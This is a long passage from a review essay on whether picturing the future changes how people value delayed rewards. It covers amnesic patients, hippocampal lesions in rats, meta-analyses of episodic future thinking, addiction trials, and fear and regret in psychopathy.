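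Someone could keep waiting as the delays get longer for reasons other than patience. In a separate task without any waiting, the patients rated the pictures as just as pleasant as other people did, and the black lines reduced their enjoyment by a similar amount. They probably didn't misjudge the length of the waits, since earlier research found that amnesic patients can estimate durations of up to at least 90 seconds.

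Patt and colleagues think that the patients failed to combine the experience of waiting with the value of the picture. A healthy person who has just sat through 20 dull seconds for a photograph may decide not to do it again, but an amnesic person may not remember how dull it was. If so, the patients lacked information about what waiting would be like, which is a fault in modelling rather than extra concern for the future. The experiment provides no direct sign of such learning, since neither group's curves changed between the first and second halves of the session, but this comparison may be too crude to detect gradual learning.

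The patients might also have been more willing to wait, in which case their curves would have dropped at longer delays. Patt and colleagues consider this unlikely because hippocampal damage has made animals less willing to wait in several experiments. But those animals had to wait for food under quite different conditions, and in at least one experiment the damage had the opposite effect. Testing delays of a minute or two would be a better way to find out.

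The study had only seven patients, and three of them had to return for another session because their first answers on one of the tasks suggested confusion or inattention. The researchers got much the same result when they analysed the original answers instead. Only one patient had a scan showing damage limited to the hippocampus. The patients also made more mistakes than the comparison group on trials with an obviously correct answer, such as a choice between a full picture now and a full picture later, but the difference was similar in the money task, where the patients discounted normally.

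This experiment limits what we can conclude from K.C.'s choices. People with amnesia seem to choose normally when they already know roughly what the options are worth, as with money, and may choose abnormally when they have to work out the value as they go. But the two tasks also differed in that one involved pictures and seconds, and the other money and years. Patt and colleagues' explanation fits the results, but their experiment can't show that experiencing the outcomes is what changed people's choices.

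### Rats that won't wait

The photograph task was an attempt to resolve a disagreement between research on people and on animals. *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain* cites several experiments in which rats with hippocampal damage discounted more steeply than healthy rats. These results had encouraged the idea that the hippocampus helps animals look ahead, and they made the normal choices of people with amnesia surprising. In their 2015 letter, Palombo and colleagues suggested that the tasks explained the difference. Researchers can't tell a rat that it will get two pellets in ten seconds, so the rat has to learn this by waiting and eating.

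Patt and colleagues' patients did choose abnormally when they actually had to wait, as this suggestion predicts. But they waited too much, while most of the rats had waited too little. The researchers propose that the patients and the rats both had trouble keeping several features of a choice in mind at once, and ignored the least noticeable one. A rat that ignores the amount of food sees only a choice between food on the left now and food on the right later, so it goes left. In the photograph task the black lines were hard to miss, so the patients may have attended to them and ignored the delay.

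A 2015 experiment by Bett and colleagues fits this proposal quite well. When the later reward was always three times the size of the earlier one, rats with hippocampal damage took longer to settle on a preference but ended up as willing to wait as healthy rats. The experimenters then changed the ratio from session to session. The damaged rats waited less than healthy rats when the later reward was two or three times as large, as if they hadn't noticed that it was larger, but waited normally when it was five times as large. If the damage had simply made them impatient, they should also have been less willing to wait when the ratio was fixed.

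The rodents most like the human patients come from a 2020 study by Masuda and colleagues. These animals lacked a hippocampal receptor that is important for learning, and they too kept choosing the larger reward as the delay grew. Hippocampal damage can therefore make animals either more or less willing to wait, which is hard to explain if the hippocampus simply makes them care about the future. The proposal that the damage makes animals ignore certain features of a choice can explain both effects, but it could also explain almost any other result unless researchers can predict which feature an animal will ignore.

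### Sweating before a card, and paying to avoid dread

The Iowa Gambling Task also requires people to learn the value of their options from experience, and people with amnesia do badly at it. McCormick and colleagues describe patients with hippocampal damage who never learned to prefer the good decks, whether or not they had to wait six seconds between cards. Ventromedial patients tend to favour the bad decks, but these patients had no preference, as one would expect of people who can't keep track of each deck's wins and losses.

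K.C. didn't learn to prefer the good decks either, and slightly favoured short-term gains. In *No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour*, Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues (2016) also gave him the Toronto Gambling Task, which measures impulsiveness and risk-taking separately and doesn't require people to remember earlier results. He was neither impulsive nor prone to take risks, so his poor score on the Iowa task probably came from his poor memory rather than indifference to later losses.

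The hippocampal patients' skin responses also differed from those of ventromedial patients. McCormick and colleagues report that the hippocampal patients' skin conductance rose before they took a card as well as after they saw the result. The earlier rise is a bodily sign of anticipation, yet these patients had no useful knowledge of the decks. Some of the Iowa group's ventromedial patients could name the bad decks but showed no anticipatory response. However, a rise before taking a card can help someone choose only if it is larger for the bad decks.

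Patt, Strang and Verfaellie (2024), in *The sign effect in temporal discounting does not require the hippocampus*, looked for signs of anticipation in choices instead. People usually discount losses less than gains, so they are keener to get $100 sooner than to put off paying $100. One popular explanation is dread, because a bill due in six months can make the wait unpleasant. Some psychologists have argued that people must imagine the wait to take this dread into account. If so, amnesia should reduce the difference between how people discount gains and losses.

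Six people with amnesia and 14 healthy people chose between gaining or losing a sum now and gaining or losing $100 later. The average gap between how much they weighed a delayed loss and how much they weighed a delayed gain was about 20 percent of the full amount in the patients and 13 percent in the healthy group, which was not a significant difference. People could also pay more than $100 immediately to avoid losing $100 later. Five of the six patients and five of the 14 healthy people did so at least once, though usually for only a few dollars extra. One patient would have paid up to $115.

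The patients also disliked losses in general more than healthy people did. When offered an even chance of winning $100 or losing some other amount, they would risk losing only about $33 on average, while healthy people would risk about $62. The researchers don't know why. The question always mentioned the loss last, so people with poor memories may have given it too much weight. Loss aversion didn't account for the gap between gains and losses, though.

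The losses were hypothetical, and nobody measured what the patients felt. Someone who dislikes owing money might pay early on principle. Patt and colleagues doubt that the patients were just following such a rule, because the extra amount they would pay varied from one choice to another. The researchers suggest that people can know, as a fact about themselves, that they hate waiting for bad news, and can pay to avoid the wait without imagining it.

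## Whether picturing the future makes people more patient

K.C. and other people with amnesia valued later money normally, even though they couldn't picture the day they would get it. In other experiments, researchers prompt people who can picture the future to do so just before they choose between sooner and later money. The sums and delays stay the same, so if people become more patient, the prompt must be responsible. That would suggest that how much healthy people value a later outcome depends partly on how they represent it, which is a reason to doubt that modelling the future and caring about it are fully separate.

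### A reminder beside the offer

In *Episodic future thinking reduces reward delay discounting* (2010), Peters and Büchel interviewed each participant about events they had planned for the coming months. The participants then lay in a brain scanner and chose between money now and more money later, such as €20 immediately or €35 in 45 days. Half the trials showed only the offer, while the rest also showed a short reminder of something the participant had planned for around the day the money would arrive, for example a word or two about a wedding in six weeks.

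People discounted less steeply when they saw the reminders. After the scan, they rated how often and how vividly each reminder had brought the event to mind, and those with more imagery had changed their choices more. *Wait for the Second Marshmallow?* (Bar, 2010), a commentary on the experiment, notes that the reminders also worked better for events that people imagined more vividly. A second experiment gave the same result and ruled out some other explanations, such as the possibility that reminders only make people think of the delay as a calendar date.

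The scans showed that activity in the anterior cingulate cortex reflected the value of the offers. Choices shifted more in people whose activity in this region was more closely coupled with activity in the hippocampus and amygdala. Benoit and colleagues found something similar in 2011 with a slightly different task, in which participants imagined spending the money itself, for example £35 in a pub in 180 days' time. In the control condition, they only estimated what the sum would buy there. Imagining the spending made people more patient, and this change was associated with stronger coupling between the medial prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus.

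Correlated activity can't establish that the hippocampus supplies a scene and the frontal cortex works out what the scene is worth. Bar also points out that the regions involved in valuing rewards overlap heavily with those involved in imagining the future, so it is hard to know which process a given signal belongs to. He raises the possibility that appreciating the value of a later reward and being willing to wait for it depend on different mechanisms. Choices about money can't separate the two because they only measure willingness to wait.

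### How large the effect is

Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit (2021), in *Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking*, pooled 174 results from 58 studies of 3,882 people. Most of the studies were about money, and some were about health choices, such as those involving food, cigarettes or alcohol. Imagining the future made people more patient, with an average Hedges' g of 0.44 (95 percent confidence interval 0.33 to 0.55). Hedges' g is the difference between the average scores with and without imagining, divided by the spread of scores between people. With an effect of that size, a typical person who has just imagined the future is more patient than about 67 percent of people who haven't.

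Ye, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of episodic future thinking on delay discounting*, found a similar figure of 0.52 from 47 studies. The two teams must have drawn largely on the same experiments, so their agreement shows the calculation is sound but adds little new evidence.

Rösch and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies widely from one result to another, with a standard deviation of about 0.4. If the true effects follow a bell curve, roughly one in seven is zero or negative. To find out when the effect is stronger, the researchers sorted the studies by what people imagined, what the control group did and who took part.

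| Feature of the study | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Positive events | 0.52 |
| Positive or neutral events | 0.44 |
| Neutral events | 0.18 |
| Negative events | −0.18 |
| Events that involve the later reward or health benefit | 0.71 |
| Future events in general | 0.39 |
| Control group thought about the future without imagining scenes | 0.55 |
| Control group imagined or recalled events outside the future | 0.43 |
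| Participants prone to impulsive choices | 0.60 |
| Other participants | 0.37 |

The figures for positive and neutral events differ significantly. The estimate for negative events comes from only a few studies, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.5. Ye and colleagues' analysis found similar effects, 0.64 for positive events and −0.03 for neutral or negative ones. *The Value of Emotion* describes three experiments that compared imagining an event with imagining nothing. Positive events made people choose the later money more often, negative events made them choose the earlier money more often, and neutral events made no difference.

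This pattern is odd if imagining an event only improves people's forecasts. A woman who pictures her boiler breaking down in January has good reason to want extra money then, so an accurate picture of a bad event should often make her more patient. If picturing bad events does make people less patient, the feeling that comes with the scene affects the choice separately from any information in it.

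In a few studies, the control group also thought about the future, but in general terms and without imagining a specific event. Imagining one still had an effect of 0.55 on patience, so among healthy people a scene seems to add something to a general thought about the future. Rösch and colleagues cite Kwan's amnesic patients as people the cues did not help, although Kwan and her colleagues concluded that cues can work in amnesia.

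Imagining the future had a larger effect on people prone to impulsive choices, such as those with obesity or an addiction. This may partly be because they have more room to change. Someone who already waits for nearly every larger sum can't become much more patient, and a non-smoker can't cut down on cigarettes. For choices about health, the effect was 0.57 in impulsive groups and a non-significant 0.13 in others. For choices about money, which matters to everybody, the difference was smaller (0.62 against 0.41) and just short of significance.

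All these averages could be too high if researchers didn't publish disappointing results. Rösch and colleagues searched for unpublished experiments, which supplied 16 percent of their results. The average effect was 0.31 in those and 0.46 in published work. The gap was not significant, and tests for publication bias gave conflicting results. One method, which estimates how many studies are missing and fills them in, added 13 and lowered the overall effect from 0.44 to 0.30. Every correction left the effect above zero, but no large preregistered replication existed when they wrote. An effect of around 0.3 or 0.4 is probably a safer guess than Ye and colleagues' 0.52.

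### Smoking, drinking and eating

People who choose to wait for hypothetical money don't actually have to wait, so it would be more convincing if people who imagined the future also smoked, drank or ate less. *Episodic future thinking modulates delay discounting in individuals with problematic substance use* (Chen, Wang and Fan, 2026) lists 21 results for people who use tobacco, alcohol, cannabis or cocaine. Discounting fell in 17 of them. Eighteen also included a measure of how much of the drug people wanted or used, and this fell in 15. Many of these measures were still hypothetical, such as how many cigarettes someone would buy at various prices. The largest study on the list, with 210 smokers, found no significant change in either discounting or demand.

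Demand for a drug and discounting don't always fall together. In three of the 21 cases, people wanted or used less of the drug without any significant change in discounting, and in two others they discounted less but wanted as much of the drug as before. Some experimenters asked people to imagine a health goal or the harm from their habit, instead of a pleasant event. Chen and colleagues report that these scenes tended to reduce demand more, but did not reduce discounting and in one study increased it. A smoker who pictures herself breathless on the stairs may want fewer cigarettes but still choose a smaller sum now over a larger one later, because she has come to care more about that one outcome but not about the future in general.

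Some evidence suggests that imagining future events reduces people's actual drinking. In an experiment by Athamneh and colleagues, described by Chen and colleagues, people with alcohol use disorder wrote about future events in the laboratory and then received text messages twice a day reminding them to imagine those events. The researchers collected daily breath samples and reports of drinking for 14 days, and drinking fell. *Episodic Future Thinking as an Intervention for Alcohol Use Disorder* (Fontes, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 64 people who wanted to drink less but had no immediate plans for treatment. Of these, 34 practised imagining future events and 30 did a control version of episodic thinking. Imagining the future reduced discounting in the short term, compared with both participants' starting levels and the control group. Over the five weeks of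 monitoring, daily practice also reduced drinks per day, while the control exercise did not.

Rösch and colleagues mention two studies of eating outside the laboratory, one measuring calories eaten in a food court and the other measuring weight loss. Both found benefits, as did some of the 12 studies in *Applications of episodic future thinking in patients with chronic diseases*. Among the others in that review, Mansouri and colleagues found no significant effect on discounting from a single session or a week of practice, and Kakoschke and colleagues found none from training on a mobile phone, whether the reward was money or food. Stein and colleagues found an effect when people used three imagined events but not when they used one. Epstein and colleagues reported one of the more striking successes, a large fall in discounting, but studied only four people.

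*Evaluating Future Thinking Priming Effects on Delay Discounting Among Young Adult Drinkers* reports another null result. The researchers measured the area under the discounting curve before and after a future-thinking exercise, and compared the change with that in a control group. The difference was 0.009, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.09. Ciaramelli and colleagues' cues raised the same measure by far more, even in ventromedial patients, so this study would very likely have detected an effect of that size. However, about a fifth of participants had erratic curves, which makes any measure of discounting less reliable. A brief exercise before the choices may also have less effect than a personal reminder beside each one.

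Many people become more patient or use less of a drug when they imagine the future, but the effect depends on details of the procedure that nobody fully understands. Clinicians should therefore not expect reliable results from simply telling a patient to imagine the future.

### Does the scene reveal what the reward is worth?

The usual explanation is that imagining a later reward lets people feel some of its value now. The prospect of €35 in 45 days is abstract, while dinner with an old friend is already appealing. On this account, people discount later money partly because they fail to appreciate what it will do for them, and picturing a specific event corrects the mistake. This would explain why positive and vivid events work best. In the studies that recorded vividness, the effect was 0.18 larger for each standard deviation increase in vividness, but fewer than a third of the articles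 reported the necessary ratings.

Most experiments ask people to imagine any pleasant future event, such as a birthday or a holiday, rather than the reward itself. The event will happen whether or not the person takes the later money, but imagining it still has an effect of 0.39. Peters and Büchel matched each event to the date of the payment, so that participants might connect the two. *Mix and Match* (O'Donnell, Hollis-Hansen and Epstein, 2018) tested whether this matters by giving some of its 160 participants events whose dates matched the delays and others events whose dates didn't. Imagining the future reduced discounting compared with thinking about recent events, and matching the dates made no difference, even though imagining a party in two weeks doesn't help people judge what $100 will be worth to them in six months.

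Isaac Kinley's doctoral thesis, *Time in mind*, turned the usual explanation into a mathematical model and tested it in several experiments, where key predictions failed. In his first comparison of imagined scenes with semantic thoughts about the future, choices shifted in both groups at 90 days, the only delay that came with a cue. After he removed extreme responses, the group that imagined scenes showed a strong shift, but he concluded that the sense of living through the event in advance may not be the cause. He suggests instead that imagining simulates the experience of concrete rewards but works differently for abstract ones. A scene of a graduation, for example, may act as a symbol that brings the goal of a degree to mind, and how much it motivates someone then depends on what they already believe and feel about that goal.

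The 0.71 in the table gives some support to the usual explanation. Scenes that involved the later reward or health benefit had nearly twice the effect of future events in general, and this remained the clearest difference after Rösch and colleagues accounted for the other features. The studies compared also differ in other ways, and the few experiments that tested both kinds of scene directly were inconclusive. Still, the simplest reading is that thinking about a pleasant future makes people somewhat more patient, and that picturing the reward itself often adds to this.

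Any pleasant scene, not only a future one, might make people more patient. Recalling a happy event uses many of the same mental processes as imagining one and should improve a person's mood just as well. Lempert and colleagues found that people were more patient after recalling positive events than after relaxing, with a standardised effect of 0.4 in one experiment and 0.29 in a follow-up. *Imagining Events Alternative to the Present Can Attenuate Delay Discounting*, from Ciaramelli's team, reports that people who recalled vivid memories discounted less than people who attended to their present experience. This may be because turning away from the present makes an immediate reward less tempting, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

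In *A fragile effect*, Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat Lempert's result. Students wrote about ten positive memories and came back three days later. Before each set of choices, they spent 14 seconds either recalling one of the memories or relaxing. Among the 58 students with usable data, recalling memories reduced discounting as measured by the area under the curve, but not by k. In a second experiment, neither specific nor general memories reduced discounting compared with counting. A third experiment compared recalling past events and imagining future ones with three control tasks. Only imagining future events reduced discounting, regardless of the control task.

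So a good mood and a vivid scene are probably not enough to make people more patient. The imagined event usually has to be in the future, and the weak results for neutral events suggest that it also has to be pleasant. Mood or distraction could still make a smaller contribution.

Newall and Peacey (2026), in *It will be worth it, in the end*, propose that people neglect the distant future mainly because they don't think that far ahead, rather than because they undervalue it. In their model, someone thinks forward from the present until they run out of attention, weighs everything up to that point sensibly, and ignores whatever lies beyond it. A student who thinks only as far as tonight considers the fun of a party but not her exam next month. Imagining next month would make her take the exam into account, without making her care any more about exams. Newall and Peacey cite a study in which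 people continued a story about a man who wakes up and begins to think about his future. Heroin users' continuations extended nine days ahead on average, compared with 4.7 years for similar people who didn't use heroin.

This explanation is plausible for the student but fits the laboratory results less well. In a discounting experiment, the later sum and its date are on the screen, so nobody overlooks them. Newall and Peacey say they mainly want to explain everyday failures, such as procrastination and overeating, where no one shows people the alternatives.

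A more deflating possibility is that participants guess what the experimenter wants. It isn't hard to do, when someone asks you to dwell on a lovely future and then offers you money now or later. Rösch and colleagues judged how easily participants in each study could have worked out its purpose. Studies where this was least likely had the largest effect, 0.53, compared with 0.38 where it was most likely and 0.20 in between. If guessing were the main cause, the studies with the most obvious purpose should have had the largest effects. People should also find it easier to guess when they make the same choices with and without cues, yet those studies tended to find smaller effects than studies with separate groups. (Imagery from one condition may carry over into the other, which would also shrink the difference.)

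Rung and Madden tested the objection more directly in 2019. They designed a control task to create an even stronger expectation that people should choose patiently, but imagining the future still had a larger effect. Given this and the results on real drinking and eating, guessing is unlikely to explain the whole effect. It could still explain part of it, because the ratings of how obvious each study's purpose was are only the researchers' judgement.

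Even if the scenes do change how people value a reward, they don't necessarily make that valuation more accurate, so greater patience isn't proof of better foresight. Rösch and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate how intense their pleasure will be and how long it will last. Someone who pictures a blissful week by the sea and saves for it may be acting on a worse forecast than someone who takes the money now without picturing the holiday. It can also be sensible to take a guaranteed reward now instead of a larger one that may never arrive.

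### Changing awareness and concern separately

The cue experiments leave it unclear whether people come to care more or are only reminded of what they already cared about. Bartels and Urminsky (2015), in *To Know and to Care*, addressed this by varying awareness and concern separately. They argue that people cut their spending only if they are both motivated to provide for their future selves and thinking about the long-term consequences of a purchase.

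The researchers changed people's concern for the future by changing how connected they felt to their future selves, meaning how much they expected their most defining traits to last. They changed awareness by prompting people to consider opportunity costs, or what else they could do with the money. Feeling more connected reduced spending only when people also considered those costs. Prompts about the costs mainly reduced spending among people who felt connected to their future selves or discounted the future less.

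Suppose two people are about to spend $200 on headphones when a $60 pair would be decent. One feels that the person who will have her bank account next year is practically a stranger, so reminding her that she could save $140 has little influence on her. The other cares a great deal about next year but isn't thinking about it in the shop, so the same reminder may be enough to change his mind. Without the reminder, both would buy the $200 pair, and an experimenter who watched only their purchases couldn't tell which of them lacked concern for the future.

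Of the experiments on healthy people, this one comes closest to showing that being aware of a consequence can leave a choice unchanged when a person cares little about the future. It also offers a way to interpret the cue experiments. If imagining a birthday mostly brings the future to mind, it should do little to increase patience in people who don't feel that the future is theirs.

Awareness of the future and caring about it are less cleanly separated than the paper's title implies. An experimenter who alters how much people expect to change by next year has altered a forecast. A man who expects his tastes to change may save less because he doubts he'll still want what he is saving for, rather than because he cares less about the person he will become. Awareness is also narrower than the ability to predict. Participants presumably already knew that they could spend money only once, and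 the prompts just made them think of it. EVR, too, may have known such things in daily life without thinking of them.

### People who picture the future poorly

If picturing the future makes people more patient, those who picture it well should already be more patient. *Episodic future thinking predicts differences in delay discounting* reports this link in young adults, and differences in the structure of the hippocampus statistically accounted for some of it. People with weak mental imagery also seem to benefit less from cues to imagine the future, according to research cited in Dubois, Kim and colleagues' (2026) *Scoping review of episodic future thinking and delay discounting*. Both findings fit the idea that picturing the future increases patience, but they are correlations, and people who form clear images may also differ from others in memory, education or how seriously they take an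 experiment.

Dubois and colleagues looked for the same connection in Alzheimer's disease, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). They found 12 studies of how people with Alzheimer's imagine the future, 18 on depression and six on PTSD. Patients with all three conditions generally described future events less specifically or in less detail than comparison groups did. Other research has found that people with these conditions also discount future rewards more steeply, although the difference isn't significant in every study and the association with PTSD is small.

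This is weaker evidence for a link than it seems, because few studies gave the same patients both kinds of test. Dubois and colleagues found one study that measured both in Alzheimer's disease, one in PTSD and none in depression. The patients who imagine the future poorly might therefore not be the ones who discount steeply. In their editorial *Exploring future thinking processes in intertemporal choice and delay discounting*, Lukinova, Godefroy and dos Santos (2026) nevertheless describe the review as having gathered evidence for a shared central mechanism. Dubois and colleagues consider such a mechanism possible, but say the lack of studies measuring both limits what anyone can conclude.

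The Alzheimer's study compared 40 patients with 42 healthy people. The patients imagined less specific future events and discounted more steeply, and those who imagined the least specific events tended to discount the most steeply. Poor imagination could be the cause, or the sicker patients may have lost more of both abilities. In a separate study, patients' discounting grew steeper over two years, as both explanations predict. K.C. discounted normally, which suggests that poor imagination alone isn't enough to make people impatient.

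In the PTSD study, people with more severe symptoms discounted more steeply, and their difficulty in coming up with specific positive events statistically accounted for some of the link. After participants did a future-thinking exercise, symptom severity no longer predicted how steeply they discounted. This would make sense if they had been impatient because they lacked pleasant scenes to imagine, and the exercise supplied some. But this is a single study, and the statistical analysis can't establish the direction of cause.

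Depression may be the most informative of the three conditions, even without a study that measures both imagining the future and discounting it. Depressed people come up with fewer positive future events than others, but several studies found that they come up with just as many negative ones, so they haven't simply lost the ability to imagine the future. In one study, people who were currently depressed discounted future rewards more steeply than people who had recovered, who discounted like anyone else. Patients who felt more hopeless also discounted more steeply.

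A hopeless person may take $50 now over $100 next year even if she cares fully about next year. If she expects to be miserable whatever happens, and can't think of anything she would enjoy spending the money on, then $100 next year is worth less to her according to her own forecast, which may be far too gloomy.

Whether cues would help these patients probably depends on why they imagine the future poorly. Dubois and colleagues suggest that practice may help people who have merely got out of the habit, but may not help those who have lost the ability through brain damage. Nobody has tested such cues in Alzheimer's disease, but the results from amnesia suggest that cues based on familiar personal events would be worth trying.

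## Psychopathy: expecting harm or regret without being deterred

A cue to imagine a future event, such as next month's party, works by bringing the future to mind. People with psychopathy may have a different problem, because they often seem to know what will follow from an action and go ahead anyway. For example, a man who has served three sentences for burglary can already picture a prison cell. According to *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?*, researchers began to study fear in psychopathic offenders because they are especially likely to reoffend, as if the threat of punishment did not motivate them enough.

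### What researchers mean by psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that combines callousness, shallow emotion and a lack of remorse with reckless or antisocial behaviour. Researchers usually measure it with the psychologist Robert Hare's revised Psychopathy Checklist. An assessor scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2, for a maximum of 40. According to *Predicting violent infractions in a Swiss state penitentiary*, the items fall into two groups. One covers emotion and dealings with other people, such as superficial charm and a lack of guilt, and the other covers behaviour and lifestyle, such as impulsivity. The first group sets psychopathy apart from other antisocial conditions, according to *Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning*.

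Most criminals are not psychopaths. *Electrodermal and Cardiovascular Activity in Psychopathy* (Ogloff, 1986) cites an estimate that 15 to 30 percent of inmates in Canadian prisons are. *The risks of unconcern* points out that psychopathic traits vary by degree and also occur in law-abiding people. EVR's case is different, although Damasio's group called his condition "acquired sociopathy".

People score higher on the checklist partly for being impulsive and lacking realistic, long-term goals. Treating a high score as evidence that someone neglects the future would therefore be circular, so that evidence has to come from experiments.

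### Waiting for a shock

In the 1950s, David Lykken found that psychopathic people sweated less than others when a buzzer warned of an electric shock. They might have been slow to learn what the buzzer meant, but Hare's countdown experiments, which began in the 1960s, largely ruled out that explanation. *The Prison Dynograph*, a critical history of his work, describes one in which prisoners watched the numbers one to twelve go by and received a shock at eight. Ogloff describes another version, in which a recorded voice counted down from five to one over 12 seconds before a 120-decibel tone. Skin conductance rose less in psychopathic prisoners than in others as the shock or tone approached.

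Prisoners can tell from the countdown when the shock will come, so they need almost no foresight. Other results also suggest that the psychopathic prisoners knew what was coming. In 1971, Hare and Michael Quinn played three different tones to 54 prisoners. A shock followed one tone, a picture of a naked woman followed another, and nothing followed the third. The psychopathic prisoners had weaker skin responses before the shock, but their heart rates changed much as other prisoners' did. Hare and Quinn suggested that both groups were aware of what each tone meant and that only the non-psychopathic prisoners felt fear. *The Prison Dynograph* interprets Hare's research as portraying psychopaths as unable to understand cause and effect, but that interpretation conflicts with Hare and Quinn's suggestion that psychopathic prisoners knew what the tones meant.

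In some of the countdown experiments, psychopathic prisoners' hearts sped up more than other prisoners' did. Hare thought this might be a way of coping that reduced the impact of the coming noise. Ogloff tested the idea with 32 male patients at a psychiatric centre in Saskatoon. In one task a loud tone always followed the countdown, while in another the patients could prevent it. The psychopathic patients showed a faster heart rate together with a small skin response only when they couldn't prevent the tone. In the other patients, heart rate and skin response both rose in both tasks. If Ogloff is right that the psychopathic patients were coping, they expected the noise and prepared for it, so they were not indifferent to it. But 32 patients is a small sample for this comparison, and hearts speed up for many reasons.

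People also can't choose to avoid the shock in the standard countdown. A weak sweat response is evidence that they feel less anticipation, but it doesn't show that the shock would have little influence on their decisions if they did have a choice.

Later research has made the weak responses look less dependable. Bertoldi, Patrick and colleagues (2025), in *Electrodermal reactivity in an aversive countdown task*, describe consistent evidence in adults that the emotional and interpersonal features of psychopathy go with weaker skin responses to threats, but their own results from 1,082 children aged nine and ten are much weaker. The children watched numbers count down from 12 to zero, then heard a one-second blast of noise at 105 decibels. Children whose parents rated them as bolder responded slightly less during the countdown, but the correlation was only −0.07, so boldness accounted for about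 half a percent of the variation. Parents' ratings of meanness and disinhibition, the other two traits in the researchers' model of psychopathy, had no significant relation to the response. These were ordinary children, not psychopathic prisoners, so the study doesn't overturn the prison results, but it does mean that researchers can infer very little about any one child from a weak response.

Bolder children also tended to respond less to the noise itself, though this effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Bertoldi and colleagues cite studies in which psychopathic offenders responded weakly to the actual shock or noise, whereas the ventromedial patients in the Iowa Gambling Task reacted normally to losses once they happened. Some people with psychopathic traits may therefore dread a noise less because they will mind it less when it comes. In that case their forecast is accurate,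 and there is no gap between what they predict and what they care about.

Two other studies found patterns that a simple theory of fearlessness would not predict. *Primary and Secondary Variants of Callous-Unemotional Traits in Community Youths* used a countdown with young people. Those who were callous and unemotional but not anxious had smaller skin responses than other participants, though not significantly so, and their heart rates differed in the opposite direction from the one the researchers expected. *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning* compared psychopaths with low anxiety (primary) and high anxiety (secondary). The primary psychopaths developed clear skin responses to a signal of something unpleasant and the secondary ones did not, although the theory would predict that the less anxious group is more fearless.

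Skin conductance may also be a poor guide to what people feel. In *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy*, Veit, Konicar and colleagues (2013) showed faces to 14 highly psychopathic violent offenders and paired some of the faces with shocks. The offenders with the weakest skin responses rated the faces paired with shocks more negatively. Sylco Hoppenbrouwers, Erik Bulten and Inti Brazil reviewed the wider research and found that psychopathic people have trouble detecting and responding to threats automatically, but found little evidence that their conscious experience of fear is impaired (summarised in Medical Xpress, *Psychopaths feel fear but see no danger*, 2016).

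### Regret that comes too late

A better test of deterrence would involve a choice. *Psychopathic individuals exhibit but do not avoid regret during counterfactual decision making* (Baskin-Sommers et al., 2016) used a gambling task to test whether people make choices to avoid regret. The participants were 62 men with a history of antisocial behaviour, such as crime, drug use or bullying. According to Quartz's *Psychopaths actually do feel regret, new research finds*, none had a formal diagnosis, and the researchers measured psychopathy with a questionnaire.

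On each trial, the men chose between two wheels with different odds. IBTimes UK's *Psychopaths feel regret, they just can't use it to adapt their behaviour* lists the possible results as losses or gains of 70 or 210 points. The men saw their own wheel's result and rated how they felt, then saw what the other wheel would have given them and rated their feelings again. Regret was measured by how much worse a man felt after learning that the other wheel had done better. By this measure, men with high psychopathy scores felt regret too.

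To find out whether expected regret also influenced the choices, researchers fit a model to them. A typical model for this kind of task predicts the choice from three differences between the wheels:

preference for wheel 1 = a × (difference in expected value) + b × (difference in risk) + c × (difference in anticipated regret)

The numbers a, b and c are the weights a person gives to each difference. Anticipated regret depends on the gap between the lowest result on the chosen wheel and the highest on the other. Suppose wheel 1 offers a 75 percent chance of winning 70 points and a 25 percent chance of losing 210, while wheel 2 offers a 25 percent chance of winning 210 and a 75 percent chance of losing 70. Both wheels are worth zero on average, and their results are equally spread out. But a player who picks wheel 1 could lose 210 when wheel 2 lands on a win of 210, a gap of 420 points. The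 largest possible gap after picking wheel 2 is 140. A player who wants to avoid regret will therefore prefer wheel 2, and one whose c is zero will have no preference.

Expected regret had less influence on the choices of men with higher psychopathy scores. In Vice's *Study says psychopaths do feel remorse*, Baskin-Sommers describes a choice in which most people should pick the less risky wheel, but the psychopathic participants tended to pick the riskier one. Frontal damage, by contrast, also weakens the regret itself, according to *Counterfactual thinking in psychiatric and neurological diseases*.

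A low c has at least two possible causes. A man may predict that he will regret a bad choice and give that regret no weight, or he may not predict it at all, which would be a fault in modelling. Joshua Buckholtz, one of the researchers, leans towards the second explanation in Harvard Gazette's *A revised portrait of psychopaths* (2017), where he calls it "almost like a blindness to future regret". The ratings can't distinguish between the two because they record how the men felt after each result, not how they had expected to feel. If the men had predicted their regret accurately before each choice and still taken the riskier wheel, that would be much better evidence of indifference.

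The regret in this experiment was also over lost points. Remorse concerns harm to somebody else, so the result doesn't imply that psychopathic people feel bad about their victims.

### Threats outside the focus of attention

Joseph Newman and his colleagues explain the weak effect of threats differently. They propose that people with psychopathy can respond to a threat but tend to miss it when concentrating on something else. A burglar absorbed in opening a lock might not think of arrest while he works, yet be quite afraid of it if somebody mentioned it.

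Newman's group tested this by measuring how strongly people startle. People blink at a sudden noise, and normally blink harder when they expect a shock. In an experiment with 125 prisoners, the researchers directed the prisoners' attention sometimes to the information that signalled a shock and sometimes to something else. Psychopathic prisoners startled normally when attending to the threat, but less than other prisoners when their attention was elsewhere.

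A follow-up with 87 prisoners, *Specifying the Attentional Selection That Moderates the Fearlessness of Psychopathic Offenders*, also varied whether the threat signal came early or late. Psychopathic prisoners startled less than others in only one of the four conditions, the one in which they had already begun to concentrate on another task when the signal appeared. If they were generally fearless, they would have startled less in the other three conditions too.

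A person can startle normally at a threat and still not be deterred by it, but Newman's group has found a similar pattern in behaviour. In experiments by Newman and Kosson (1986) and Arnett, Smith and Newman (1997), psychopathic offenders were worse than other offenders at learning to hold back punished responses when they were focused on winning rewards, but not when avoiding punishment was the main aim. This is some of the best evidence against pure indifference, because people who gave no weight to a penalty would have no reason to avoid it in either case.

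On this account, psychopathic people know enough to predict the harm, but the prediction doesn't influence them when they choose. The ventromedial patients who were told to look at the eyes had a similar problem, since this simple instruction made up for some of their lost ability to judge faces.

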